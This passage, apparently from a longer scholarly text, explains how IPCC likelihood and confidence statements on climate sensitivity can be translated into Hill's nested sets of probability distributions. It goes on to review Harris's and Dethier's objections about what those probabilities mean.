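Hill's model starts from a chain of nested sets of probability distributions, but the IPCC states its findings in sentences. To apply the model to these findings, an analyst has to work out which distributions each sentence excludes, and at which confidence level. The Fifth Assessment's three findings on climate sensitivity show why this requires care.

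The IPCC had high confidence in its findings about values from 1.5 to 4.5 °C and values below 1 °C, but only medium confidence that the probability of values above 6 °C was at most 10%. Most people would probably conclude that scientists have strong evidence about low and middle values and weaker evidence about very high ones.

That reading causes problems when someone draws inferences from the findings. If the probability that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C is at most 10%, the probability that it is 6 °C or lower is at least 90%. These statements are equivalent and should have the same confidence, so the IPCC has in effect also reported, with medium confidence, that sensitivity is very likely no higher than 6 °C. But this range includes all the low and middle values, where the evidence seemed strong.

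The finding on the middle range causes a similar problem. If the probability of 1.5 to 4.5 °C is at least 66%, the probability of a value above 6 °C can't exceed 34%. (The IPCC's "unlikely" stops at 33%, but its boundaries are fuzzy enough to include 34%.) The 34% limit follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence finding, so it should have high confidence too. Values above 6 °C, which seemed to be a medium-confidence subject, therefore have a high-confidence finding as well.

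### What the confidence term grades

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, describe the solution they proposed in 2018 as an incremental systematisation of the IPCC's existing language. They attach the confidence term to the whole likelihood statement, because evidence must be for a claim and agreement must be on one. In the 6 °C finding, that claim is that the probability of such a value is at most 10%.

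The conflict then disappears. Scientists can have medium confidence that the probability is at most 10% and high confidence that it is at most 34%. Similarly, someone guessing a stranger's age can be fairly sure he is between 35 and 40 and very sure he is between 25 and 50.

Confidence trades off against precision, so without new research a team can raise its confidence by widening the probability range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on evidence and agreement, and both can be higher for a wider range. A study too coarse to tell a probability of 10% from one of 20% may still show that it is below a third. Two research groups that disagree over whether the probability is 5% or 15% also agree that it is below a third.

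Taken to the extreme, the trade-off produces a useless range, because every probability lies between 0 and 100%. In its 2005 guidance, the IPCC told authors not to trivialise statements just to increase their confidence, though "confidence" meant something different then. Bradley and colleagues point out that the 2010 guidance gives no advice on how to manage the trade-off, even though any team that reports a range at a single confidence level has already chosen a balance. In a 2017 analysis of the uncertainty terms used across the Fifth Assessment, Mach and colleagues found that some teams adjusted their likelihoods to reach a particular confidence level.

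Harris (2025), in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, objects to raising confidence without new evidence. Bradley and colleagues attribute such opposition to an overzealous Bayesianism. The disagreement depends largely on what the probabilities represent, which the next section discusses.

### The translation, step by step

Once each confidence term belongs to a likelihood statement, an analyst can build the sets mechanically:

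1. Choose one uncertain quantity and divide its possible values into ranges, with a boundary wherever a finding has one.
2. Rewrite each finding as a floor or a ceiling on the probability of one or more ranges, and note its confidence level. If a likelihood has no stated confidence level, the guidance implies high or very high. Entering it as high is the safer choice, because entering it as very high might credit the authors with more than they claimed.
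3. For each confidence level, collect the findings stated at that level or a higher one.
4. Put into that level's set every distribution that satisfies all the findings collected for it.
5. Check that the smallest set contains at least one distribution.

In symbols, the set for confidence level *c* is

$$L_c=\{\,p : p \text{ satisfies every finding stated at level } c \text{ or higher}\,\}$$

The sets are automatically nested. A distribution in the medium set has to satisfy the findings at medium, high and very high confidence. A distribution in the high set has to satisfy only those at high and very high confidence, so the high set contains everything in the medium set and usually more.

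The protocol works even when the quantity has no finely divided scale. The Fifth Assessment reports that monsoon onset dates are likely to come earlier or not to change much. That finding involves only two outcomes, the reported one and a substantial delay, and the protocol gives the delay a probability of at most 34%.

Findings without a likelihood drop out at step 2, because they contain no probability to turn into a floor or a ceiling. Inferring a probability from the confidence term would turn the confidence scale back into a probability scale, which the 2010 guidance was written to prevent. It would also count confidence twice, since the same term would set both the probability and the level at which it applies. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021), for example, treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not". That may be how lawyers would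 understand the phrase, but it would give every medium-confidence finding a probability above 50%.

### Five ranges of climate sensitivity

The 2013 findings have boundaries at 1, 1.5, 4.5 and 6 °C, which make five ranges. The findings become three inequalities:

| Finding | Inequality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C | P(1.5–4.5) ≥ 66% | High |
| Extremely unlikely below 1 °C | P(below 1) ≤ 5% | High |
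| Very unlikely above 6 °C | P(above 6) ≤ 10% | Medium |

The medium set contains the distributions that satisfy all three, and the high set contains those that satisfy the two high-confidence ones. The very high set contains every distribution, since the IPCC attached very high confidence to none of the findings. (The Fifth Assessment also calls climate sensitivity positive. That rules out values below zero, but it leaves the probabilities of the five ranges unconstrained.)

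Sorting a few invented distributions makes the test concrete:

| Distribution | Below 1 °C | 1–1.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C | 4.5–6 °C | Above 6 °C | Smallest set that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 75% | 9% | 6% | Medium |
| B | 1% | 4% | 70% | 8% | 17% | High |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 34% | High |
| D | 10% | 15% | 45% | 20% | 10% | Very high |

Distribution B violates only the medium-confidence limit on the probability of values above 6 °C, so it first appears in the high-confidence set. D violates both high-confidence findings, so it appears only in the set that contains every distribution.

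Taking the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in a set gives to a range produces the bounds:

| Range | Medium confidence | High confidence | Very high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 °C | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–100% |
| 1–1.5 °C | 0–34% | 0–34% | 0–100% |
| 1.5–4.5 °C | 66–100% | 66–100% | 0–100% |
| 4.5–6 °C | 0–34% | 0–34% | 0–100% |
| Above 6 °C | 0–10% | 0–34% | 0–100% |

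Medium and high confidence differ in only one row. The IPCC made no direct finding about 1 to 1.5 °C or 4.5 to 6 °C, so the 34% ceilings for those ranges are what remains after assigning 66% to the middle range. The high-confidence ceiling for values above 6 °C is calculated the same way, and it may be that no one on the author team thought a 34% probability was reasonable there. Distribution C, which puts all the remaining probability above 6 °C, is in the high-confidence set only because no high-confidence finding excludes it.

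The table loses some of the information in the sets. At medium confidence, the ceilings for the four outer ranges add up to 83%, but the combined probability of those ranges cannot exceed 34%. A calculation that uses every ceiling at once would include distributions that the findings exclude, so a decision rule has to work with the sets themselves. This is fairly easy because the three findings only set minimum and maximum probabilities. If two distributions satisfy such a limit, any average of them does too, so the sets are convex. The sets also include their own boundaries, so they are closed, as Hill's formal conditions require.

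The Sixth Assessment kept the same approach to likelihood and confidence, as Dethier (2023) notes, so the same steps should work on its findings. The hardest finding to translate is that 2 to 5 °C is very likely, because the two ends of the range have different confidence levels. One reasonable reading allows up to 10% probability below 2 °C at high confidence, and adds the requirement of at least 90% between 2 and 5 °C only at medium confidence. Another reading divides the probability outside the range equally, so each end gets at most 5%.

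On the first reading, the medium-confidence ceiling of 10% now applies to values above 5 °C, rather than only above 6 °C as in 2013. The high-confidence ceiling for values above 6 °C is still 34%, because the newer report also calls its central range, 2.5 to 4 °C, only "likely". Someone whose losses begin at 6 °C and who needs high confidence would get the same number from both reports, despite eight years of further research and a much narrower central range.

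### When findings are consistent

A collection of findings about one quantity is consistent if some chain of nested sets fits all of them. Under the protocol above, this means that one distribution must satisfy every finding at every level. If such a distribution exists, it belongs to the smallest set and therefore to all the larger ones. Distribution A satisfies all the 2013 findings, so they are consistent.

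Suppose the IPCC had said, with high confidence, that a sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C is likely and, with medium confidence, that one above 4.5 °C is likely. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and the ranges don't overlap, so their combined probability would have to be at least 132%. The lower confidence in the second finding doesn't remove the contradiction, because every probability distribution in the medium-confidence set has to satisfy both findings.

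Harris quotes a stricter definition of a probability range from the 2018 proposal, under which a finding of 0–10% means that the lowest probability in the set is 0 and the highest is 10%. The five-range sets also meet this definition. But a team would contradict itself under it by giving an outcome a ceiling of 10% with high confidence and a range of 0–33% with medium confidence, because the medium set lies inside the high set and so can't contain a probability above 10%. Under the looser rule, the medium-confidence finding would only be redundant.

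The stricter definition is hard to apply to findings that use the IPCC's fixed terms. If a team's distributions give an outcome a probability between 6% and 9%, the closest term is "very unlikely", which means 0–10%. Treating 0% and 10% as exact bounds would attribute to the team distributions it never considered. The stricter definition works better when authors write their own numbers.

Checking an actual report would usually involve only one or two sets for each quantity, so a chapter team or a reviewer could do it. Successive versions of the IPCC guidance have recommended formal methods for eliciting probabilities from experts. Those methods also need a standard like this, because the people running them have to know when two answers contradict each other.

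### The confidence partition and its five curves

In 2017 Bradley and colleagues presented the chain in another form, which they call a confidence partition. It divides all possible distributions into a centre and a series of rings. The centre contains the most plausible distributions, and each ring contains those that enter the chain at the next confidence level. A simple example is the probability of rain tomorrow:

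| Part of the partition | Probability of rain | Nested set up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ (centre) | 0.4–0.6 | L₀: 0.4–0.6 |
| P₁ | 0.3–0.4 or 0.6–0.7 | L₁: 0.3–0.7 |
| P₂ | 0.1–0.3 or 0.7–0.9 | L₂: 0.1–0.9 |
| P₃ | everything else | L₃: 0–1 |

Adding the rings one after another gives the nested sets, and subtracting each set from the next gives back the rings, so the two forms contain the same information. A forecaster with these beliefs is more confident that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 than between 0.4 and 0.6. She has less confidence in P₁ alone than in the centre, because P₁ covers only the values on either side of the centre.

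For climate sensitivity, each member of the partition is a curve showing how probability is spread over the temperature scale. Bradley and colleagues drew five curves, two in the centre and three in the first ring. They associated the central two with medium confidence and all five together with high confidence. For concreteness, they gave every curve a lognormal shape, which rises quickly from zero and falls slowly towards high values, because most estimates of climate sensitivity from observations have roughly this shape.

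One of the two central curves gives almost no probability to values above 6 °C and the other gives just under 10%, so the medium-confidence range is 0–10%, which matches the IPCC's finding. Across all five curves, the highest probability above 6 °C is 20%, so the chain also supports a finding of 0–20% with high confidence. For values below 1 °C, the five curves give 0–5%, which is the IPCC's finding, and the two central ones give at most 1%, which would be "exceptionally unlikely" with medium confidence. The five curves give the range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C a probability between just over 60% and nearly 100%. That is only roughly "likely", so the drawing relies on the IPCC's fuzzy boundaries.

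The chain therefore contains a probability range for every interval of temperature at both confidence levels, and the IPCC published three of these ranges. The curves are an illustration, and Bradley and colleagues deny that their proposal commits author teams to any particular procedure for reaching confidence judgements. Hill's conditions also require each set to be convex, and a set of two curves is not. Adding every weighted average of the two curves would make the set convex without changing any of the ranges, because an average of two probabilities lies between them.

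### Widest sets and filled-in sets

The high-confidence ceiling for values above 6 °C is 20% in the five curves and 34% in the five-range table. Both chains fit the published findings, which exclude many chains but don't determine a single one. Bradley and colleagues give two reasons. The IPCC doesn't assess some questions, such as the chance of rain in London next week. When it assesses a question, it usually gives one probability range and one confidence level. If it reports with medium confidence that an outcome is likely, a reader can infer at least medium confidence that the outcome is more likely than not, since that is a weaker claim. But the IPCC's confidence in the weaker claim could also be high or very high, and the report doesn't specify.

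The gaps are largest at the ends of the confidence scale. The climate sensitivity findings rule out no probability distributions at very high confidence. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the experts' true set at that level could be too wide to be informative, but it could also be fairly narrow, and the IPCC doesn't report which. No findings have low or very low confidence, so the protocol gives those levels the same set as medium. A decision maker with a trivial choice might prefer the scientists' single best distribution, but the findings don't contain one. The Sixth Assessment does give a best estimate of 3 °C, as Harris reports, but a central value doesn't determine how probability is spread around it.

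An analyst can respond to the gaps by using the widest sets, which include every distribution that the findings don't exclude, as in the five-range table. Or she can fill in the missing judgements, for instance by assuming a lognormal shape or asking experts for a high-confidence ceiling on the top range.

Anyone with the printed report can reproduce the widest sets, but these sets include some very strange distributions. For example, the high-confidence findings don't exclude a 66% chance that sensitivity is 3 °C and a 34% chance that it is 20 °C. The five-range table hides this because it treats all values above 6 °C alike. If damage keeps growing with temperature, the planner must add her own upper limit on sensitivity. Otherwise, the lowest expected utility will depend entirely on temperatures that no scientist takes seriously.

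Filled-in sets avoid such results, but they contain judgements that the IPCC didn't publish. If a single analyst makes those judgements, the method can be called ad hoc as easily as choosing one number from a range can. Experts on the subject are better qualified to fill the gaps, but they need to provide their own traceable account.

The choice of set matters under maximin because enlarging a set can lower an option's worst expected utility but never raise it, so the widest sets favour options with a guaranteed result. If a risky option beats a guaranteed one on the widest set for a given confidence level, it also beats it on every filled-in set for that level. If it loses on the widest set, it may still win on a narrower one, and the analyst then has to decide whether the missing judgements are worth asking for. It seems better to start with the widest sets and fill them in only where the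 decision depends on it, because this shows which judgements matter. Bradley and colleagues leave the question open, saying that other ways of generating the partition deserve exploration, as do ways of using the partial information without adding structure.

### Low rainfall and low temperature

Decisions often depend on more than one quantity. In an example from Bradley and colleagues, one IPCC team reports with high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another reports with high confidence that low temperature is likely. A farmer may want to know how likely the two are together.

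Whether the combination is likely is a matter of ordinary probability. If each has a probability of 66%, the combination could have a probability as low as 32%:

| | Low temperature | Not low |
|---|---|---|
| **Low rainfall** | 32% | 34% |
| **Not low** | 34% | 0% |

If the two were independent, the probability of the combination would be about 44%, and if they always occurred together, it would be 66%. The findings rule out none of these cases, so the high set contains distributions of each kind, and the farmer can conclude with high confidence only that the combination has a probability of at least 32%. "Low rainfall and low temperature together are likely" doesn't follow at any confidence level. To say more, the two teams would have to assess how rainfall and temperature vary together.

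Every distribution in the high set satisfies both the rainfall finding and the temperature finding, so the model requires high confidence in the joint claim "low rainfall is likely and low temperature is likely". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find this implausible.

The worry grows with the number of findings. Under the 2005 guidance, high confidence meant a chance of about 8 in 10 of being correct. If ten such findings were independent, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 11%. The nested sets don't reflect this decline, because the high set has to satisfy every high-confidence finding together, however many there are. A planner who relies on dozens of findings from different chapters at once may well be less sure of the whole collection than of any single finding. The 2010 guidance allows confidence to be read as a grade of the evidence, not a chance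 that can be multiplied, but this concern remains under that reading. The planner also has to assume that the chapters mean the same thing by "high confidence".

### Two answers to one question

Authors can have more confidence in a wider probability range, so they can report two ranges for the same question. Bradley and colleagues give the example of a climate sensitivity above 6 °C having a probability of less than 10% (medium confidence) and less than 20% (high confidence). They report finding no such pair in the IPCC's work and no good reason for the unwritten convention of giving only one confidence level.

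For the five-range example, that one extra statement would lower the high-confidence ceiling on the top range from 34% to 20% and leave the other rows as they are. The analyst would no longer need to choose between a wide set and a guess at that point. Calling the top range "unlikely (high confidence)" instead would add almost nothing, because the finding on the middle range already limits it to 34%. The IPCC's likelihood scale has no term with a ceiling between 10% and 33%, so a useful second statement would need its own numbers, which the guidance allows.

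Bradley and colleagues have another reason for wanting findings reported at two confidence levels. Authors who publish only one may appear to recommend it, even if they chose it only because it allowed the most informative statement. In Hill's model, the policymaker chooses the level, and an insurer and a school board reading the same finding could need different ones.

Bradley and colleagues accept that reporting every question at all five confidence levels would be impractical. They suggest encouraging authors to give a second level where the evidence allows it and the result would be informative. They also suggest that policymakers say at the start of an assessment which levels they will need. The list of requests would be long because their needs would differ by topic, and assessment authors would have to understand the levels in the same way as policymakers.

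### Confidence first, or likelihood alone

The 2010 guidance implies a different order, in which authors assess their confidence first and consider a likelihood afterwards. Mastrandrea and colleagues made this order explicit in a 2011 article. Authors don't yet have a probability range when they assess their confidence, so that confidence can only concern the outcome itself. Each outcome then has one fixed confidence level, and the trade-off can't arise. But the puzzle about values above 6 °C returns, and the IPCC would have to prevent it in some other way if it kept to this order.

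It could require a single confidence level for all findings about the same quantity. The finding on values above 6 °C would then lower the other two to medium confidence, although the evidence for them is better. Or it could leave the consequences of a finding without a confidence level. Neither the 34% ceiling nor the statement that sensitivity is very likely no higher than 6 °C would then have one. This avoids contradictions, but an analyst couldn't use confidence levels in any further calculation, because a decision model works entirely with consequences of the published findings.

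In 2017, Mach and colleagues instead recommended that the IPCC prefer to present likelihood alone. Harris describes their proposal as eliminating the confidence scale, though a preference allows exceptions. Their approach is simpler for ordinary readers, who find two scales hard to follow, and a likelihood by itself is easier to quote correctly. Report authors could get some of that benefit by moving confidence terms from the summary to the traceable account.

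Dropping the confidence term, though, discards information that is useful for decisions. If two policies each rely on a finding that some benefit is likely, a report that gives only likelihoods offers no reason to prefer the policy backed by many consistent studies. All the findings would also define a single set of probabilities, which would reduce Hill's model to maximin.

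## Deciding what the probabilities in the sets stand for

An analyst can build nested sets from the IPCC's findings without asking what kind of probability they contain. The arithmetic is the same whether the 10% ceiling on the probability of a climate sensitivity above 6 °C describes a physical chance, the opinion of the IPCC's authors or the output of a statistical model. A planner needs to know which it is, because she has to multiply that number by a utility and use the result to decide what to build.

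The philosopher Margherita Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that Bradley and colleagues never settle what the probabilities in the sets stand for, and that the IPCC could not use their proposal coherently under any plausible answer. She considers each answer in turn and advises the IPCC to look for a different approach.

### Candidate chances

An objective chance is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, like a loaded die's tendency to land on six. If the sets contain candidate chances, one distribution is correct and the authors don't know which. Confidence can then mean how strongly they believe that a given set contains the correct one. Statisticians often work this way. They may assume that a machine makes faulty parts at a fixed but unknown rate, spread their belief over the possible rates, and revise it as they inspect more parts.

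Harris accepts that this is coherent and notes that the IPCC could then tie each confidence level to a range of degrees of belief. That would reverse the 2010 reform, which removed the numbers from the confidence scale. It would also make Hill's model largely unnecessary, because a Bayesian with degrees of belief over all the candidate distributions can average them into one and use expected utility.

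She objects that this answer misdescribes climate science. To estimate climate sensitivity from the historical record, researchers need inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how much the particles in polluted air have offset the warming. They give each input a distribution, often one they openly call subjective. They then draw many combinations of inputs, compute the sensitivity each combination implies, and plot the results. The width of the resulting curve comes mostly from gaps in knowledge. Better measurements of the particles would narrow the curve, although the planet would be no different.

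Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, makes a similar point about the finding that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years. Because that period either was the warmest or wasn't, he thinks the probability is most naturally read as a degree of belief. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018), the paper Harris criticizes, is less clear. It describes likelihoods as "the scientific estimate of chances", which at least suggests the objective reading she rejects. She allows that the paper's proposal might work in theory wherever the probabilities are objective.

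### Beliefs on all the evidence

Harris finds it more plausible that each distribution describes what an IPCC author could believe after considering all the available evidence. A Bayesian forms such a distribution by starting with one over the possible values, called the prior, and shifting probability towards the values that make the evidence less surprising. The result is called the posterior. Two authors with the same evidence can reach different posteriors because they started from different priors or disagreed about how a piece of evidence bears on the question. A panel may therefore have a set of posteriors.

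Hardly any such posteriors exist. Harris cites Sherwood and colleagues, who in 2020 published one of the first ambitious attempts to combine the different lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single probability distribution. They acknowledged that their result depends on one particular prior and on treating the lines of evidence as independent, and that it makes no allowance for "unknown unknowns". They tested some alternatives, including other priors, and left others for future work. Climate sensitivity is also a favourable case, because it has a long history of probabilistic estimates and physics constrains it fairly well. Author teams have nothing comparable for monsoon rainfall, so they would have no posteriors to sort into tiers.

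A team with a hundred posteriors would still need a way to rank them. Harris knows of no attempt, in either the theory of imprecise probability or applied Bayesian statistics, at a principled ranking of distributions that all fit the evidence. Anyone ranking them would have to decide, for instance, whether an odd prior counts against a distribution more than a doubtful assumption of independence does, and she sees no agreed grounds for deciding that.

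Both complaints assume that author teams start with probability distributions. The protocol in the previous section starts with findings and ranks distributions by the confidence of the findings they contradict. Distribution B, which puts 17% on values above 6 °C, entered the chain one level later than distribution A because it contradicts a finding that the IPCC made with medium confidence. Nobody had to compare A with B, and the IPCC didn't have to write either of them down. In 2013 it published a 10% ceiling on the probability of values above 6 °C without a synthesis like the one Sherwood and colleagues attempted seven years later. It did need to judge how well the evidence supported the ceiling, but IPCC teams already make that judgement for every finding they grade.

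A team still needs reasons for giving the 10% ceiling medium rather than high confidence, and those reasons may be no more than a shared professional sense of the literature. But this is much easier than producing a principled ordering of every possible posterior.

### Curves from separate studies

Harris suspects that Bradley and colleagues had something simpler in mind. Their 2017 illustration used five lognormal curves, and a footnote justifies that shape by citing a survey of published estimates in the IPCC's 2007 report. This suggests a procedure in which authors collect curves from the literature, put the most credible ones in the centre and add the rest in tiers. An author team could do this, and it seems to give confidence a natural meaning, because the wider sets draw on more studies.

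Harris objects that each study uses only part of the evidence. One study's probability curve may be based on the temperature record of the industrial era and another's on the climate of the distant past. Neither curve represents anyone's overall belief about climate sensitivity, even that of the researchers who produced it, because they know about the other evidence too. Harris concludes that the lowest and highest probabilities across such curves are arbitrary.

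A small calculation supports her. Suppose that before any evidence comes in, climate sensitivities below and above 2 °C seem equally plausible. One line of evidence, used alone, brings the probability of a value below 2 °C down to 5%. Another, independent of it, brings the probability down to 15%. A set made of these two curves gives a range of 5–15%. Someone who uses both lines of evidence multiplies the odds:

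$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{3}{17}=\frac{3}{323}$$

These odds amount to a probability of about 0.9%, well outside the range. A planner who takes the worst case across the two curves can also underestimate the danger. If two independent lines of evidence each give a harmful outcome a probability of 60%, together they give it about 69%. The Sixth Assessment Report uses the same reasoning when it notes that two independent lines of evidence against a sensitivity below 2 °C make the combined probability of such a value lower than either gives alone.

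One of the journal's reviewers suggested to Harris that the curves might be like experts who reason imperfectly but give roughly correct answers, and that confidence could reflect which of them the authors trust. She replies that a curve built on part of the evidence isn't anyone's overall estimate. That seems right for independent lines of evidence, but less convincing for studies that use much the same data and differ in method, because the spread between their curves shows how far the answer depends on choices that nobody has been able to settle.

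In their reply of May 2025, Bradley and colleagues say that Harris misread them, since their proposal doesn't commit author teams to any specific procedure for producing confidence judgements. The earlier paper supports this. In it, Helgeson and colleagues define when graded findings are consistent with one another, but leave author teams to decide how precisely to describe each outcome. An objection to collecting curves from the literature therefore applies only to one way of filling the sets, and not to the use of sets.

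Bradley and colleagues also dispute Harris's claim that nobody at the IPCC works like this, and say that the Sixth Assessment used a version of the procedure. They probably mean its sea-level projections. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* describes how the report's authors generated "p-boxes", pairs of bounds around a group of distributions, for the year 2100. This precedent would show that an author team can carry out the procedure under a real deadline, but not that the resulting ranges have a clear meaning. That depends on whether the distributions inside the bounds are rival estimates of the whole quantity or each represent only part of the evidence for it.

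### Keynes's weight of evidence

Helgeson and colleagues say that confidence, when it qualifies a likelihood, expresses something like what the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921 called the weight of evidence. They include the quantity, quality and diversity of the evidence in its weight. Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is the direction in which it points.

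Hill replaces the two coins from earlier with two urns, each containing 100 balls that are black or white. Someone draws balls from each urn, putting each one back before the next draw. Half of her draws from each urn are black, but she has made two draws from the first urn and a million from the second. The balance of evidence is the same for both urns, but the weight is much greater for the second. Keynes thought that weight ought to influence choices, but found its role "highly perplexing" because he had no principle for calculating how much influence it should have. Hill offers his own maxim as an answer, because it ties the weight that a judgement needs to the importance of the decision.

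Harris objects that weight can't distinguish the confidence levels of sets in a nested chain. If every distribution in the chain takes account of all the available evidence, every set has the same evidence behind it. All the sets should then have the same confidence level, so the chain no longer distinguishes levels of confidence.

She can see only one way to make the weight differ, which is to use a little of the evidence at the lowest level, add more at the next, and recalculate the distributions each time. But the resulting sets might not be nested. For example, the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C might be 10–20% based on the historical record alone, and 0–5% after adding evidence from past climates, a range that doesn't contain the first. Harris makes a related complaint about Hill's urns, where a person can become more confident merely by being less precise, without any new draws.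 She takes this as a sign that the foundations of his account are confused.

This is partly right. Hill's two urns differ in the evidence for the same claim, whereas a single chain contains different claims based on the same evidence. If weight means the amount of evidence, it fits only the comparison between urns. Harris adds that Jochen Runde, an economist who studied Keynes, found at least two conceptions of weight in Keynes's book, neither of which includes the quality or diversity of evidence.

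But the same evidence can support one claim better than another. Suppose the observer who made two draws from the urn began by treating every proportion of black balls as equally plausible. Based on the same two draws, she should put about 30% on the proportion lying between 0.4 and 0.6, about 70% on its lying between 0.25 and 0.75, and nearly 100% on its lying between 0.01 and 0.99. After 100 draws, half of them black, she should put more than 95% on even the narrowest range. A Bayesian who started from the same prior would agree with all of these figures, so a less precise claim can reasonably have more support.

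Climate sensitivity is a harder case than the urn, because the urn holds an actual proportion of black balls that the evidence bears on. When the probabilities are degrees of belief, "the probability of a value above 6 °C is at most 10%" doesn't describe a fact of that kind. It has to mean something like "the evidence doesn't justify a degree of belief above 10%". Scientists can grade claims like this, as the IPCC does, but they can't check the grades the way they could check a claim about the urn by counting the balls.

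If correct, this argument would undermine the decision rule more than Harris's others, which concern where the distributions come from. If a wider set had no better support than a narrow one, Hill's maxim would give the planner no reason to use the wider set for a bigger decision. She would pass up good options for no benefit. The urn example shows that wider claims can have better support, which is enough for the maxim to remain useful, though how much better the support is for climate findings is a matter of judgement.

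Bradley and colleagues blame opposition to the confidence–precision trade-off on "overzealous Bayesianism". The clearest example is a Bayesian with a single distribution. If her probability for a value above 6 °C is 6%, then "at most 10%" is a true description of her opinion, and there is nothing for her to be more or less confident about. A chapter team that reviews hundreds of papers seldom has a single distribution, so it needs a way to describe which claims it can support and how well.

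The objection doesn't fully refute Harris. She considers sets of beliefs as well as single ones, and her argument about separate studies requires only that people combine independent evidence before they state a probability, which non-Bayesians also do.

### Two kinds of statistics behind one word

Harris and her opponents mostly argue about what the IPCC's probabilities should mean. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) traces published likelihoods back to the studies behind them to work out what they currently mean.

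The Fifth Assessment Report says that greenhouse gases likely contributed between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The range comes from two studies that used classical statistics and reported 90% confidence intervals. (Statistical confidence is unrelated to the IPCC's confidence scale.) A method that produces such intervals captures the true value in 90% of repeated uses. The report says explicitly that its attribution results have this classical meaning.

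For climate sensitivity, the same report draws on Bayesian studies. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the evidence and a prior. But the researchers who ran the studies chose the priors, often taking them from groups of experts or designing them to favour no particular value. Dethier therefore doubts that the resulting likelihoods express what the IPCC's own authors believe. If he is right, the reading that Harris calls the most plausible doesn't describe the IPCC's present reports, though it could still be adopted in future ones.

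A classical error rate can look like a Bayesian probability but mean something different. Suppose one in 100 suspected causes is real, and a classical test always detects the real ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100 suspects, it flags the real one and about five false ones, so a flagged suspect has only about a 17% chance of being real, despite the 5% error rate. The prior odds of human influence on the climate are far better, so the gap between the error rate and the chance that a finding is wrong should be much smaller there, but a planner can't assume it is zero.

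The IPCC also combines the two kinds of statistics in a single number. The Sixth Assessment compares three studies that estimate how much warming humans had caused by each of four periods. For the latest period, 2010–2019, the estimates are as follows:

| Study | Human-caused warming by 2010–2019 | Status of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues (2021) | 0.89–1.17 °C | 90% interval, Bayesian |
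| Gillett and colleagues (2021) | 0.92–1.30 °C | 90% interval, classical |
| Haustein and colleagues (2017) | 0.94–1.22 °C | 90% interval |
| IPCC | 0.8–1.3 °C | "Likely" |

The IPCC chose the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covers all three, so "likely" refers to neither a classical confidence level nor a Bayesian posterior.

IPCC authors may also adjust a likelihood after the statistical analysis. The two studies behind the 1951–2010 estimate implied "very likely", but the IPCC called the range "likely" to allow for uncertainties that the studies had left out. For example, both studies had to estimate the error in the climate models' simulated responses, but there is no perfect method for this and they used different ones. Dethier suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they know that an omitted uncertainty would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence if they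 can't tell whether it would weaken or strengthen it. He acknowledges that the IPCC's chapters don't follow this principle consistently. The change to "likely" also resembles the trade-off that Bradley and colleagues defend, because the authors chose a wider probability range so that they could be more confident in it.

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the method its authors considered best. He calls this a "thin" or deflationist interpretation. It suits a body that has to summarise research done with many different methods, and it still lets readers compare how well the evidence supports different hypotheses. However, a thin 90% generally shouldn't be used in an expected-utility calculation, unlike a Bayesian posterior of 90%.

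He doesn't think a purely Bayesian IPCC would escape the problem. Every study relies on idealisations, so even that IPCC's posterior would be only imperfect evidence about how uncertain people should be, and he advises extreme care before anyone uses such numbers in a decision. The problem affects every rule that multiplies probabilities by utilities. Broome's planner, who picks a single number from the IPCC's range, has the same difficulty as Hill's.

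### What the planner has to accept

In Hill's model, the probabilities in the sets are the decision maker's own. His theorem derives the nested sets from her preferences, so each set describes what she believes at some level of confidence, wherever she got those beliefs. The planner therefore has to decide whether to adopt the IPCC's numbers as her own.

If the numbers were known chances, she would have little choice but to adopt them as her own probabilities. According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, a rational person who knows that an event has a 10% chance, and knows nothing else relevant, believes to degree 10% that it will happen. Most of the IPCC's findings are not known chances, so she has to decide how far to defer to the authors.

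She can defer to them fully. She then reads "very unlikely (medium confidence)" as a probability of at most 10% for a sensitivity above 6 °C, with moderate support for that limit. The protocol and the decision rule both work as described, but she is responsible for treating all the IPCC's likelihoods as the same kind of number. For any finding her decision depends on, she should check whether the likelihood came from classical or Bayesian methods, which the traceable accounts or the studies they cite will often show. If she needs to fill gaps between the findings, she should ask experts for judgements based on all the evidence rather than use the curves from separate studies.

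She can instead follow Dethier and treat the 10% as a score. The score doesn't limit her beliefs until she, or an expert she trusts, decides what probability it justifies. This step adds a judgement that the IPCC didn't publish and that another expert might make differently.

Sometimes the choice makes no difference to what she builds. When the sturdy plan was worth 85, the cheap plan was better at any probability below 15%, so she would still build it if conversion raised the ceiling from 10% to 14%. But when the sturdy plan is worth 96, the cheap plan is better only below 4%. If she takes the 10% ceiling at face value and uses maximin, she builds the sturdy plan, but if an expert persuades her that the score justifies a ceiling of only 3%, she builds the cheap one.

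## Checking that authors and readers mean the same by the terms

A planner who adopts the IPCC's numbers as her own assumes that "medium confidence" indicates the same quality of support in every chapter, and that she reads "very unlikely" as the authors meant it. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### How author teams use the scales

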